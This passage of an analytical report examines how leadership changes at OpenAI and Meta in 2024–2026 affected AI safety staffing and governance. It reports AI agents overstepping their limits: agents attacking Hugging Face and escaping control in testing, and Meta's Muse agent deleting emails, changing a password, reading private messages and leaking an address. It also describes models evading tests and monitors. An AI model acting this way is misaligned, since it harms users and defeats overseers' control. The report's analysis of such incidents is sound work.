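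| Johannes Heidecke | Told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving | Safety teams moved under a research executive |
| Fidji Simo | Stepped down in July 2026 for health reasons | The same safety merger, in the same week |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Stopped leading Preparedness by August 2026 | Disputed |
| Chloé Bakalar | Left by August 2026 | None known |

### The exits of late 2024

Murati and two senior researchers announced they were leaving on the same day that Altman named Achiam to lead Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The shared date is weak evidence that the exits led to the new team, because Murati's departure came as a surprise and Altman is unlikely to have planned a team in the hours after hearing of it.

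According to Kahn's sources, Murati and McGrew were both involved when OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute. If they were the main obstacle, safety researchers should have found compute easier to get after they left. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would show whether this happened, but they are private.

AGI Readiness closed a month later. Obsolete's *OpenAI is nothing without its people* reproduces the farewell message from Brundage, who led the team. Its economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of the staff joined other teams. Brundage was also arranging for Achiam, who was still building Mission Alignment, to take over some of the projects. At least some of the work therefore continued under other names, but Rosie Campbell could not find a suitable post, which shows that not all of it survived.

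Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He accepted that a company needs some limits on publication but said OpenAI's had "become too much" for him. He also thought that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He did not complain about his team's staff or compute, and he said he was excited to see OpenAI investing more in safety culture. OpenAI may have closed the team because he was leaving, since it might have seen little reason to keep a team built around a departing adviser.

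Safety teams do not always disband when their leader leaves. Weng led OpenAI's safety systems work, and when she left, Heidecke took over and the teams continued.

Some of these people would have left anyway. Obsolete reported that only five of the 29 then-OpenAI authors on four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 were still at the company in October 2024. Its author conceded that five years is a very long time at a start-up. Showing that safety staff were leaving unusually fast would require the same count for people who had written papers on making models more capable.

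### Preparedness and Mission Alignment in 2025 and early 2026

Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team after OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry to other research in mid-2024. In April 2025 he announced that he had left the role three weeks earlier to become an intern on a healthcare AI team. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to build things again. An OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams now shared the Preparedness work and decisions about safety governance had moved to a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group.

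Later that year Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research on mental health, left the company, and in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to a timeline by Gizmodo (2026). Platformer reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

Mission Alignment had little in common with Superalignment, though Gizmodo guessed that it was the successor. Superalignment was a technical research team with a claim on a large amount of compute, while Mission Alignment was a group of seven people that had inherited projects from AGI Readiness. Closing a team of that size would barely change the number of safety staff, which Zico Kolter put at roughly 200 in May 2026.

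It may have mattered more for particular projects. Anything that Brundage handed to Achiam in late 2024 needed to be reassigned about 16 months later, and a project can easily lapse when its staff move twice. A list of those projects, with the names of anyone still working on them in mid-2026, would show how much of the work had survived.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness. OpenAI would have had little reason to recruit a new leader from a rival if it wanted to wind down its work on catastrophic risk.

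### The merger of safety and research in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 WIRED reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI had reorganised its safety teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Zeff, who wrote the WIRED report, had seen a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain would report to Glaese as interim head of safety systems. Stan said it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

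It is unclear whether Heidecke left because of the merger. Zeff wrote that Heidecke's departure "follows" the reorganisation, which suggests that the merger came first, though the word might describe only the order in which staff heard the news. Achiam announced his exit that same week, after nine years at OpenAI and five months after losing his team. If the merger did come first, both exits more likely resulted from reorganisations than caused them.

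WIRED reported the merger before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, so the merger was not a response to the attack. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, and much of the August coverage presented it together with the exits and the reorganisation. OpenAI did have earlier warnings. When it launched GPT-5.6 in the week of the merger, it said that the model showed worrying kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with its predecessors. But in his memo, Mark Chen attributed the merger to faster training and earlier releases, which he said had given OpenAI "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before.

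Fidji Simo, Altman's second-in-command, also stepped down that week. She had been on extended medical leave, and The Next Web reports that she became a part-time adviser after being diagnosed with a chronic illness. This is the closest OpenAI has come to a chance departure, one caused by death, illness or something else unrelated to the company's policies. Such departures are normally the best kind for estimating a leader's effect, but Simo ran products rather than safety, and Greg Brockman had already been leading the product teams in her absence. Any effect on safety work would have begun when her leave did, so comparing June with August would miss it.

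Brockman kept the product teams and also took charge of how OpenAI sells its products. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a source who said Brockman was working with more customers and teams than ever and hoped to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. An executive with those goals might well want faster launches, but Mark Chen announced the safety merger, and it is not publicly known whether Brockman had any part in it.

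Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had also left by mid-August. She had held the post for less than a year, according to Axios. Whether OpenAI replaces her with someone of equal rank would be better evidence about resources than her exit.

Commercial leaders were also leaving, including chief revenue officer Denise Dresser and former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap. The Next Web reports that Business Insider counted twelve executive departures in 2026. An unnamed insider told Axios that the exits were an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, but that source may have had an interest in describing them that way.

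Testing whether safety leaders were more likely to leave than other executives requires knowing how many safety leaders there were to begin with. Suppose OpenAI had 40 executives, five of them in safety, and twelve left, including three from safety. Safety would have lost 60% of its leaders and the rest of the company 26%. If ten of the 40 had worked in safety, both groups would have lost 30%.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

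On 11 July, Chen noted in Engadget that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness. In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risks. Several outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the Financial Times report and so add little to the evidence.

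"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) and other outlets. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

Much of the arrangement is undisputed. The Financial Times reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that different people lead the work on different risks. Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness but stayed at OpenAI to study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The Next Web reported that nobody appears to have lost a job.

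The two sides disagree about whether these people still form a team and, apparently, about what changed in July. Engadget corrected *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) to say that Scandinaro's move was the only change. If so, the leaders for each subject must already have been in place, but the Financial Times described OpenAI as giving them new responsibilities. OpenAI's 2025 statement that several teams shared the work gives Engadget's version some support, although OpenAI could have brought the work together under Scandinaro and then split it again. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

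Staff lists and budgets from June and September 2026 would probably settle whether OpenAI disbanded the team. If the same people still had a shared budget and combined their findings into one assessment, OpenAI would be right to call them a team. If the cyber and biology groups had separate budgets and rarely worked together, "disbanded" would be a fair description even if everyone kept their job.

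Preparedness lost Scandinaro, who had no other responsibilities. Jain is in charge of both Preparedness and OpenAI's other safety systems. If she divides her week equally between five areas, she will spend one day on catastrophic risk, while Scandinaro could spend five. Strong leaders for each subject might make up for that, but someone still has to notice when a model's cyber skills and its ability to act on its own are more dangerous in combination than separately.

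OpenAI could still act on a worrying test result after the reported break-up. In early August, it slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities might have reached the company's "critical" level. The Next Web counts this in favour of the new arrangement, but the evidence is fairly weak, since the tests may have begun under Scandinaro and OpenAI had just suffered a very public cyber incident.

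### Integration and independence

Mark Chen argued for the July merger on the grounds that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. GPT-4o shows why this could matter. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test that model's safety before its launch. A team that first sees a model nine days before launch can't finish a three-week test. A team that works alongside the developers can start testing during training and, if it finds a problem, ask them to change the training data. Close to launch, the main choices are to delay the model or release it with the problem.

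A separate team may also write warnings that nobody acts on, because its members are not building the model. The Next Web says many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Holmes raised the same possibility two years earlier in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024), when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division.

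The argument for independence is that a separate team can defend findings its colleagues don't want to hear. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. She may learn sooner than her predecessors would have that a safety researcher thinks a model needs another month of work, but the delay would also be a problem for her own research programme. A head of safety outside research could take the disagreement to Altman or the board, and someone would then have to decide it openly. Inside one department, the disagreement might end without anyone else learning of it. The Next Web makes the related point that regulators and staff could hold a named team responsible for its judgement.

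Which argument is stronger depends on what was holding safety work back. If safety staff saw models too late, integration should help. If they saw the problems in time but were overruled, putting them under a research executive could make matters worse. OpenAI's history offers some support for both arguments. The GPT-4o team was short of time, while executives turned down the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

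Both sides would expect integrated staff to raise fewer objections before launches, so a fall in the number would not settle the question. Staff might object less because they had already fixed the problems, or because they had learned to keep quiet. The invented figures below show how to distinguish these explanations. Each row describes 25 serious problems.

| | Fixed during training | Raised just before launch | Found only after release |
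|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| After it, if integration works | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| After it, if staff hold back | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Late objections fall from 15 to 5 in both versions, so only the other two columns can tell them apart. OpenAI would also have to record who overruled an objection and why. Real figures would be harder to interpret, because newer models may have more problems and people outside the company will probably find only some of the problems that remain after release.

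OpenAI could also place most safety staff with the developers and keep a small separate group to check their work. Outside organisations can do some of that checking, and OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's role is closer to that of safety staff placed with the developers, since it will help OpenAI's researchers find faults in models during training, though it will also publish its findings.

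These assessors don't report to Glaese, but OpenAI decides what they can see and has promised them access to internal models, source code, training data and staff. Whether they can publish an unwelcome finding without OpenAI's permission will matter at least as much as their access.

### The firing of three safety researchers

How far staff should cooperate with outsiders was already contentious at OpenAI. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

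All three had argued for keeping advanced models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer, some AI company staff discussed new designs that would do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody could read it. Balesni wrote a proposal that companies avoid these designs. He said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

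On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's latest model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later OpenAI fired them in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

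OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives the full statement of 9 October, in which OpenAI's research leaders also said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They said the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

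The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for his warnings about monitoring. Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni thought OpenAI had put its near-term interests ahead of safety.

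Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The three had criticised the industry in public while they worked there, and Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad to be allowed to say so. Criticism alone had evidently not led OpenAI to fire him. But the company fired three prominent advocates of the same cause on the same day and, by their account, gave them nothing in writing. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence, but it could show it to an independent reviewer.

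The Journal reports that OpenAI's investigators also questioned other employees. If those who had used disappearing messages but never argued about monitoring kept their jobs, that would support the researchers' account, whereas if OpenAI fired or disciplined them too, that would support the company's.

The case also bears on the July merger. People familiar with METR's investigation told the Journal that its scope had caused friction inside OpenAI. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access, while Glaese, according to OpenAI, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. A vice-president in charge of both research and safety has to weigh the two against each other, and defenders of independence worry about that conflict. But a separate head of safety might have made the same choice. Under its own agreement with METR, Anthropic gives METR's staff access much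 like an employee's but also tells its own people not to share model designs.

Three people are about 1.5% of the 200 safety staff in Kolter's count. The larger harm may be that others become more cautious. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve monitorability and support open discussion. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

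The November agreement with METR is more informative than the statement. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it did not. However, OpenAI had promised independent assessments in an accord with the White House, so the agreement may reflect political pressure as much as a change in its own views.

### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson resigned in the same period. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, Robinson wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He could not recall a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes, reactors or the financial system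 safe.

Robinson's criticism is only partly about resources. Hiring experienced safety engineers costs money, and careful planning takes time that a company might prefer to spend on the next model. But he told the podcast host Ezra Klein that the problem with alignment was that "we don't know how", rather than a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, a lab could double its alignment staff and still not know how to make a much more capable model safe. It would have to slow down until researchers learned how, which requires authority over development more than headcount.

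Achiam, who had worked with Robinson, said the core of Robinson's critique was correct. He thought safety practices that had been good enough for the models of 2025 were no longer sufficient. Brundage also agreed with Robinson but said the problem was not limited to OpenAI. Their support makes the criticism more credible, although both, like Robinson, had left the company, and neither attributed the problem to a particular change of leader.

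### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing of advanced models. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of "an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth and rapid development above safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

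According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its work. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, give up any profits from that conduct, and pay penalties of up to $2,500 for each proven violation. Bonta also referred to 80 known incidents, which OpenAI had itself reported as cases where it lost control of agents during testing; these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

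OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta's description of OpenAI's culture is an allegation that no court had ruled on when the state filed suit.

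Some of the alleged failures came before the changes of July 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models gained access to private data from Australian government websites in June, before WIRED reported the safety merger and while Scandinaro still ran Preparedness. The changes are therefore unlikely to have caused that incident, unless the merger was already disrupting safety work weeks before it became public. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain internal records showing who approved the tests and whether any safety staff objected.

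## Meta: Superintelligence Labs and Yann LeCun's departure in 2025

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company at the end of 2025. For years he had publicly dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. He thought most people in the field worried too much about the dangers of advanced AI, whereas many of the people who left OpenAI thought the company didn't take them seriously enough. If leaders' beliefs determine how many resources a lab gives to safety, Meta should have given it more after LeCun left.

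Meta published much more about safety after LeCun left, but it had started hiring for safety work months earlier, and he had long had little control over the company's main models.

### What LeCun controlled

LeCun joined the company in 2013 to lead its Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) lab, according to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*. Associated Press (2025) reported that he gave up the directorship in 2018 but remained chief AI scientist. Joelle Pineau began directing the research division in 2023. News reports often still called LeCun the head of FAIR, which overstated his authority.

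LeCun also had little to do with Llama, Meta's family of language models. The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role* reports that he said he had a "very indirect" role in the first Llama and pushed for the open release of the second. From early 2023, a separate generative AI team built Llama 2, 3 and 4. LeCun had a reason to distance himself from Llama, because Llama 4 had disappointed people, but other evidence fits his account. He reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, until June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). People familiar with the AI unit said that FAIR and the product teams competed for computing power, R&D World reported. LeCun complained that the product teams ignored many of FAIR's new ideas.

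LeCun's exit is a poor test of whether a sceptical leader holds back safety spending, because he didn't run the language-model team and is unlikely to have decided how many people tested its models. He may have influenced Meta's safety work in other ways. For instance, researchers who worried about catastrophe may have chosen not to work at a company whose best-known scientist thought they were wrong, though that effect would be very hard to measure.

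LeCun's support for open releases probably mattered more. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back. But Meta was already growing more cautious about open releases while LeCun was chief scientist. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, in his 2025 manifesto on superintelligence, mentioned "novel safety concerns" and said Meta had to be careful about what it released openly. Competition could also explain this caution, since an open release gives rivals the model.

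### Meta's safety teams before 2025

In March 2023, Meta told Fortune that ethics was still a cornerstone of its AI research. Eight months later it broke up its Responsible AI team, which had worked to understand and prevent harm from the company's AI. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Meta was putting more resources into generative AI and that most of the team would join the group building it. Verdict reported that the rest went to the AI infrastructure division. A Meta spokesperson said the changes would help the company scale its safety work.

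Moving the staff could be relabelling, like Google's transfer of its responsible-AI teams to DeepMind five months later. The Llama developers gained colleagues who knew how AI systems cause harm, but it is unknown whether those colleagues kept working on that problem. Neither news report gave the size of the team. LeCun was chief AI scientist at the time, but he did not run either of the groups that took in the staff.

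Meta published the first version of its safety framework in February 2025, so it had written rules on severe risks before it changed its AI leadership. The framework is a better starting point than FAIR's papers for judging how carefully Meta tested Llama, because FAIR concentrated on long-term projects outside language models.

### The reorganisation

In June 2025 Meta invested in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Wang the company's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). The eleven recruits Zuckerberg announced included seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic (Jackson, 2025, *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*).

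The new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also came from OpenAI. He reported directly to Zuckerberg, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*. When he took the job, he wrote that he looked forward to building superintelligence and "aligning it to empower people", VentureBeat reported. LeCun kept his title, so Meta now had two chief scientists, and Zhao worked on the models that mattered most to the company.

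In August Wang divided Superintelligence Labs into four parts. This was Meta's fourth overhaul of its AI work in under six months, according to *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again* (Glover, 2025).

| Part | Job | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Train the largest models | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR | Long-term research | Rob Fergus and Yann LeCun |
| Products and Applied Research | Put models into Meta's products | Nat Friedman |
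| MSL Infrastructure | Run chips and data centres | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel |

All of these leaders, including LeCun, now reported to Wang. FAIR had worked much like an academic lab, but Wang wanted its research to go straight into TBD Lab's training runs. None of the four parts was a safety organisation, though any of them may have included safety staff.

Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, which had grown out of the former generative AI team, and moved its members to products, infrastructure and FAIR. On 22 October Meta cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that the cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reported that TBD Lab was unaffected. Wang argued in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

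Neither report gave the number of safety staff who lost their jobs. Responsible AI staff had moved into generative AI and infrastructure in 2023, and any who stayed with those groups were probably in the parts of the company that Meta cut. Particle News, a weaker source, reported that Meta also told its risk division it would eliminate several jobs as it replaced manual reviews with more automated ones, but gave no exact number. Meta said it was helping most affected employees find other jobs inside the company, so some safety staff may have lost one post and found another.

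### Why LeCun left

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a start-up, with Meta as a partner. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the reasons he gave in an interview with the Financial Times. He said that staying had become "politically difficult". He considered Wang inexperienced in research and didn't think anyone should tell a researcher like him what to do. He also called language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, while Meta's new recruits were fully committed to them.

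A dispute over safety resources was not among these reasons for LeCun's departure, so reverse causation is less of a worry here than at OpenAI. But the reorganisation probably contributed to his departure and also gave Meta new AI leaders and plans, so it confounds any link between his departure and later safety changes.

### Alignment and security staff

Summer Yue, Scale AI's vice-president of research, joined Superintelligence Labs in July 2025 to work on alignment and safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* (2025). IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* adds that she had also been Scale's director of safety and standards, and that she became a director at Superintelligence Labs. Both sources are weak, but The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* also describes her as a Meta safety researcher. In February 2026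 an AI agent began deleting her emails, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

The company has since advertised for researchers to join a Safety Alignment team. The advert, Meta's *AI Research Scientist*, lists designing new alignment methods and training models to follow Meta's safety policies among the duties. By July 2026 Superintelligence Labs also had a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment. (Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.)

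In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders and some other employees of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI agents. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, would report to Friedman, who ran products, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, would report to Fergus at FAIR. The hires clearly added safety staff, though much of their expertise is in stopping outsiders from misusing or hijacking AI systems. Meta's new leadership may have had little to do with the hiring, since the company was about to sell agents to the public and needed people who could secure them.

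Meta has not published a headcount for any of these teams. The alignment staff may therefore have grown while the October cuts reduced the total number of people working on safety.

### The revised framework

On 8 April 2026 Meta published the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, together with Muse Spark, the first model built by Superintelligence Labs. The framework sorts models into three levels by their risk before safeguards. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties. It is "critical" if developing it further could substantially contribute to one, or if releasing it would uniquely enable a catastrophe that no safeguard could prevent. Meta can release a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

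The main addition is a section on loss of control, which means that people permanently lose the ability to direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta looks for two failures of control that many of the disasters that might follow would require, rather than trying to list every disaster. In the first, Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before release, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. In the second, Meta can no longer monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitors or learns to evade them.

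This section conflicts with LeCun's view of the technology, because someone who thinks language models are a dead end has little reason to worry that one will evade its monitors. Meta published it about five months after he announced his exit, but his departure may not have made any difference, since he had never controlled the rules for releasing Llama.

The framework also created the post of director of alignment and risk, though it doesn't name the holder. The director carries out risk assessments and answers to the chief AI officer, who must provide staff, money and computing power "sufficient to perform state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This is the closest any Meta document comes to promising resources for safety. The requirement is harder to check than OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute because it gives no figure.

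The director's power to stop a release is unclear. One passage lets either the director or the chief AI officer ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Another requires the chief AI officer's approval for a release. If the director wanted another month of testing and Wang did not, the first passage could support either of them, but the second suggests Wang would win. Wang also ran the lab that trained the models, so he had much the same conflict of interest as Mia Glaese at OpenAI. Meta has an internal governance team outside the product groups and is developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously. Those reports would go to the governance team, but also to Wang and the director.

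### What the Muse Spark reports contain

Meta promised a safety report with each major release. It published one for Muse Spark and another for Muse Spark Contemplating, a version in which several AI agents work on a problem together. Its report on the next model, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), came out on 9 July and is more than 100 pages long.

Before Meta added safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 was at the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons, and the company could not rule out the same level for cyberattacks. It judged the risk of loss of control to be moderate or lower. After adding safeguards, it judged all three risks to be moderate or lower and released the model.

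The report also compares the two versions on tests of both safety and skill.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts to get forbidden content (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| Successful attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment score (lower is safer) | 47.7 | 1.1 |
| Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 8.0% | 4.8% |
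| Cybersecurity challenges solved (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |

The newer model was much harder to misuse and also refused fewer harmless requests, so Meta had not made it safer just by training it to refuse more. Meta ran the newer model without the released product's outer safeguards, so these are not failure rates for ordinary use. Gains this large in three months suggest that someone put a lot of work into them.

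There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. First, Muse Spark 1.1's score on a test of situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances, also rose from 29.3 to 55.1. A model that can tell when people are testing it may behave better in tests than in use. Second, the scores measure results rather than resources. A team of ten with a good new training method could produce the same improvement as a team of fifty without one.

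Wang's arrival may have influenced how Meta tests its models. Before releasing Muse Spark, Meta's researchers used PropensityBench, a safety test that Scale AI helped develop, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Someone who had led safety work at Scale would naturally think of it, but a team with no link to Scale could also have chosen it.

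### The delay of Muse

Meta released Muse, an agent that uses apps and software on a person's behalf, on 8 September 2026. The Muse Spark model powers it, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes Muse itself as a model. A week after the release, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post. He argued that labs already had good reasons to be careful, because nobody wants an agent that disobeys and labs face liability for harm.

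Zuckerberg argued in his post that labs could act on their own without calling for everyone to slow down, and the delay was his best example. He had a reason to make it sound impressive, but The Indian Express supports the basic claim. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said Meta had a version of the agent it could have released by April, and the company then spent months on its safety features. In tests with employees, the agent had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. The delay hurt Meta commercially, since a start-up called Instinct released a popular agent first.

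Three people with knowledge of an August meeting told the newspaper that the delay ended when Zuckerberg, afraid of losing ground to Instinct, said Muse was ready despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew that Muse had changed a user's password without permission in a recent test. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had acted because of pressure from Instinct. After the release, Muse read one user's private messages without permission and gave another user's address to a seller.

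If the sources are right, Zuckerberg had the final say over the release, whatever Wang thought. The new framework would have done little to help anyone who wanted to wait, because it covers only catastrophic risks, which don't include a changed password.

In the same post, Zuckerberg said Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people rather than racing towards AI that improves itself. We can't tell from this how much goes to safety, because a lab that used 80% of its compute to serve customers could use all, some or none of the other 20% for safety research.

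### Other reasons for the change

The risks Meta tests for grew as its models became more capable. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that Muse Spark was more capable than the company's earlier models and that this made a new approach to safety possible. Meta had previously trained models situation by situation, but it could teach Muse Spark the reasons behind its rules because the model could reason about them. The framework also requires safeguards for a high-risk model that a weaker one does not need. Meta would therefore have needed more safety work for a model like Muse Spark even if LeCun had stayed and Wang had not joined.

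New laws probably also played a part. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who report dangers. Meta's revised framework covers all of these and cites "evolving regulatory requirements" as a reason to publish more reports. Some parts, such as the detailed account of loss of control, may go further than the law required, which would make them better evidence of what Meta's leaders wanted.

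The new staff may have brought habits from their previous employers. By mid-August 2025 Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, including more than 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google, according to Glover. People who had worked at labs that produced safety reports might well expect to write them at Meta. Meta's terminology fits this explanation, since OpenAI also uses "preparedness" for its work on severe risks and "model spec" for its description of how models should behave. But Meta could have copied both terms from OpenAI's website.

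The order of events also counts against LeCun's exit as the cause. Suppose Meta had 40 safety staff in May 2025, 55 that November, when he announced his exit, and 75 in May 2026. The staff would have grown by 15 in the six months before the announcement and by 20 in the six months after. At the earlier pace it would have reached 70 anyway, which leaves only 5 people for his exit to explain. The real numbers are private, but Yue's hiring in July 2025 suggests that some growth began before LeCun left.

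Wang's beliefs could still affect Meta's resources for safety. He ran a company that did safety research, and a former colleague joined Meta's safety staff within weeks of his move. But he arrived along with a new division, dozens of recruits and a plan to build much more capable models, so nobody outside Meta can separate his influence from the effects of those changes.

Zuckerberg chose Wang and was chief executive both when Meta broke up the Responsible AI team and when it published the new framework, so his leadership alone cannot explain why Meta did more on safety in 2026 than in 2023. His priorities may have changed, or the same commercial priorities may have led him to different decisions. In 2023 he wanted to catch up in generative AI, and safety staff were available to help. In 2026 he was selling an agent with access to people's messages and passwords, and he argued in September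 that any lab that neglected alignment would fall behind.

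## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: safety resources moved while the chief executive stayed

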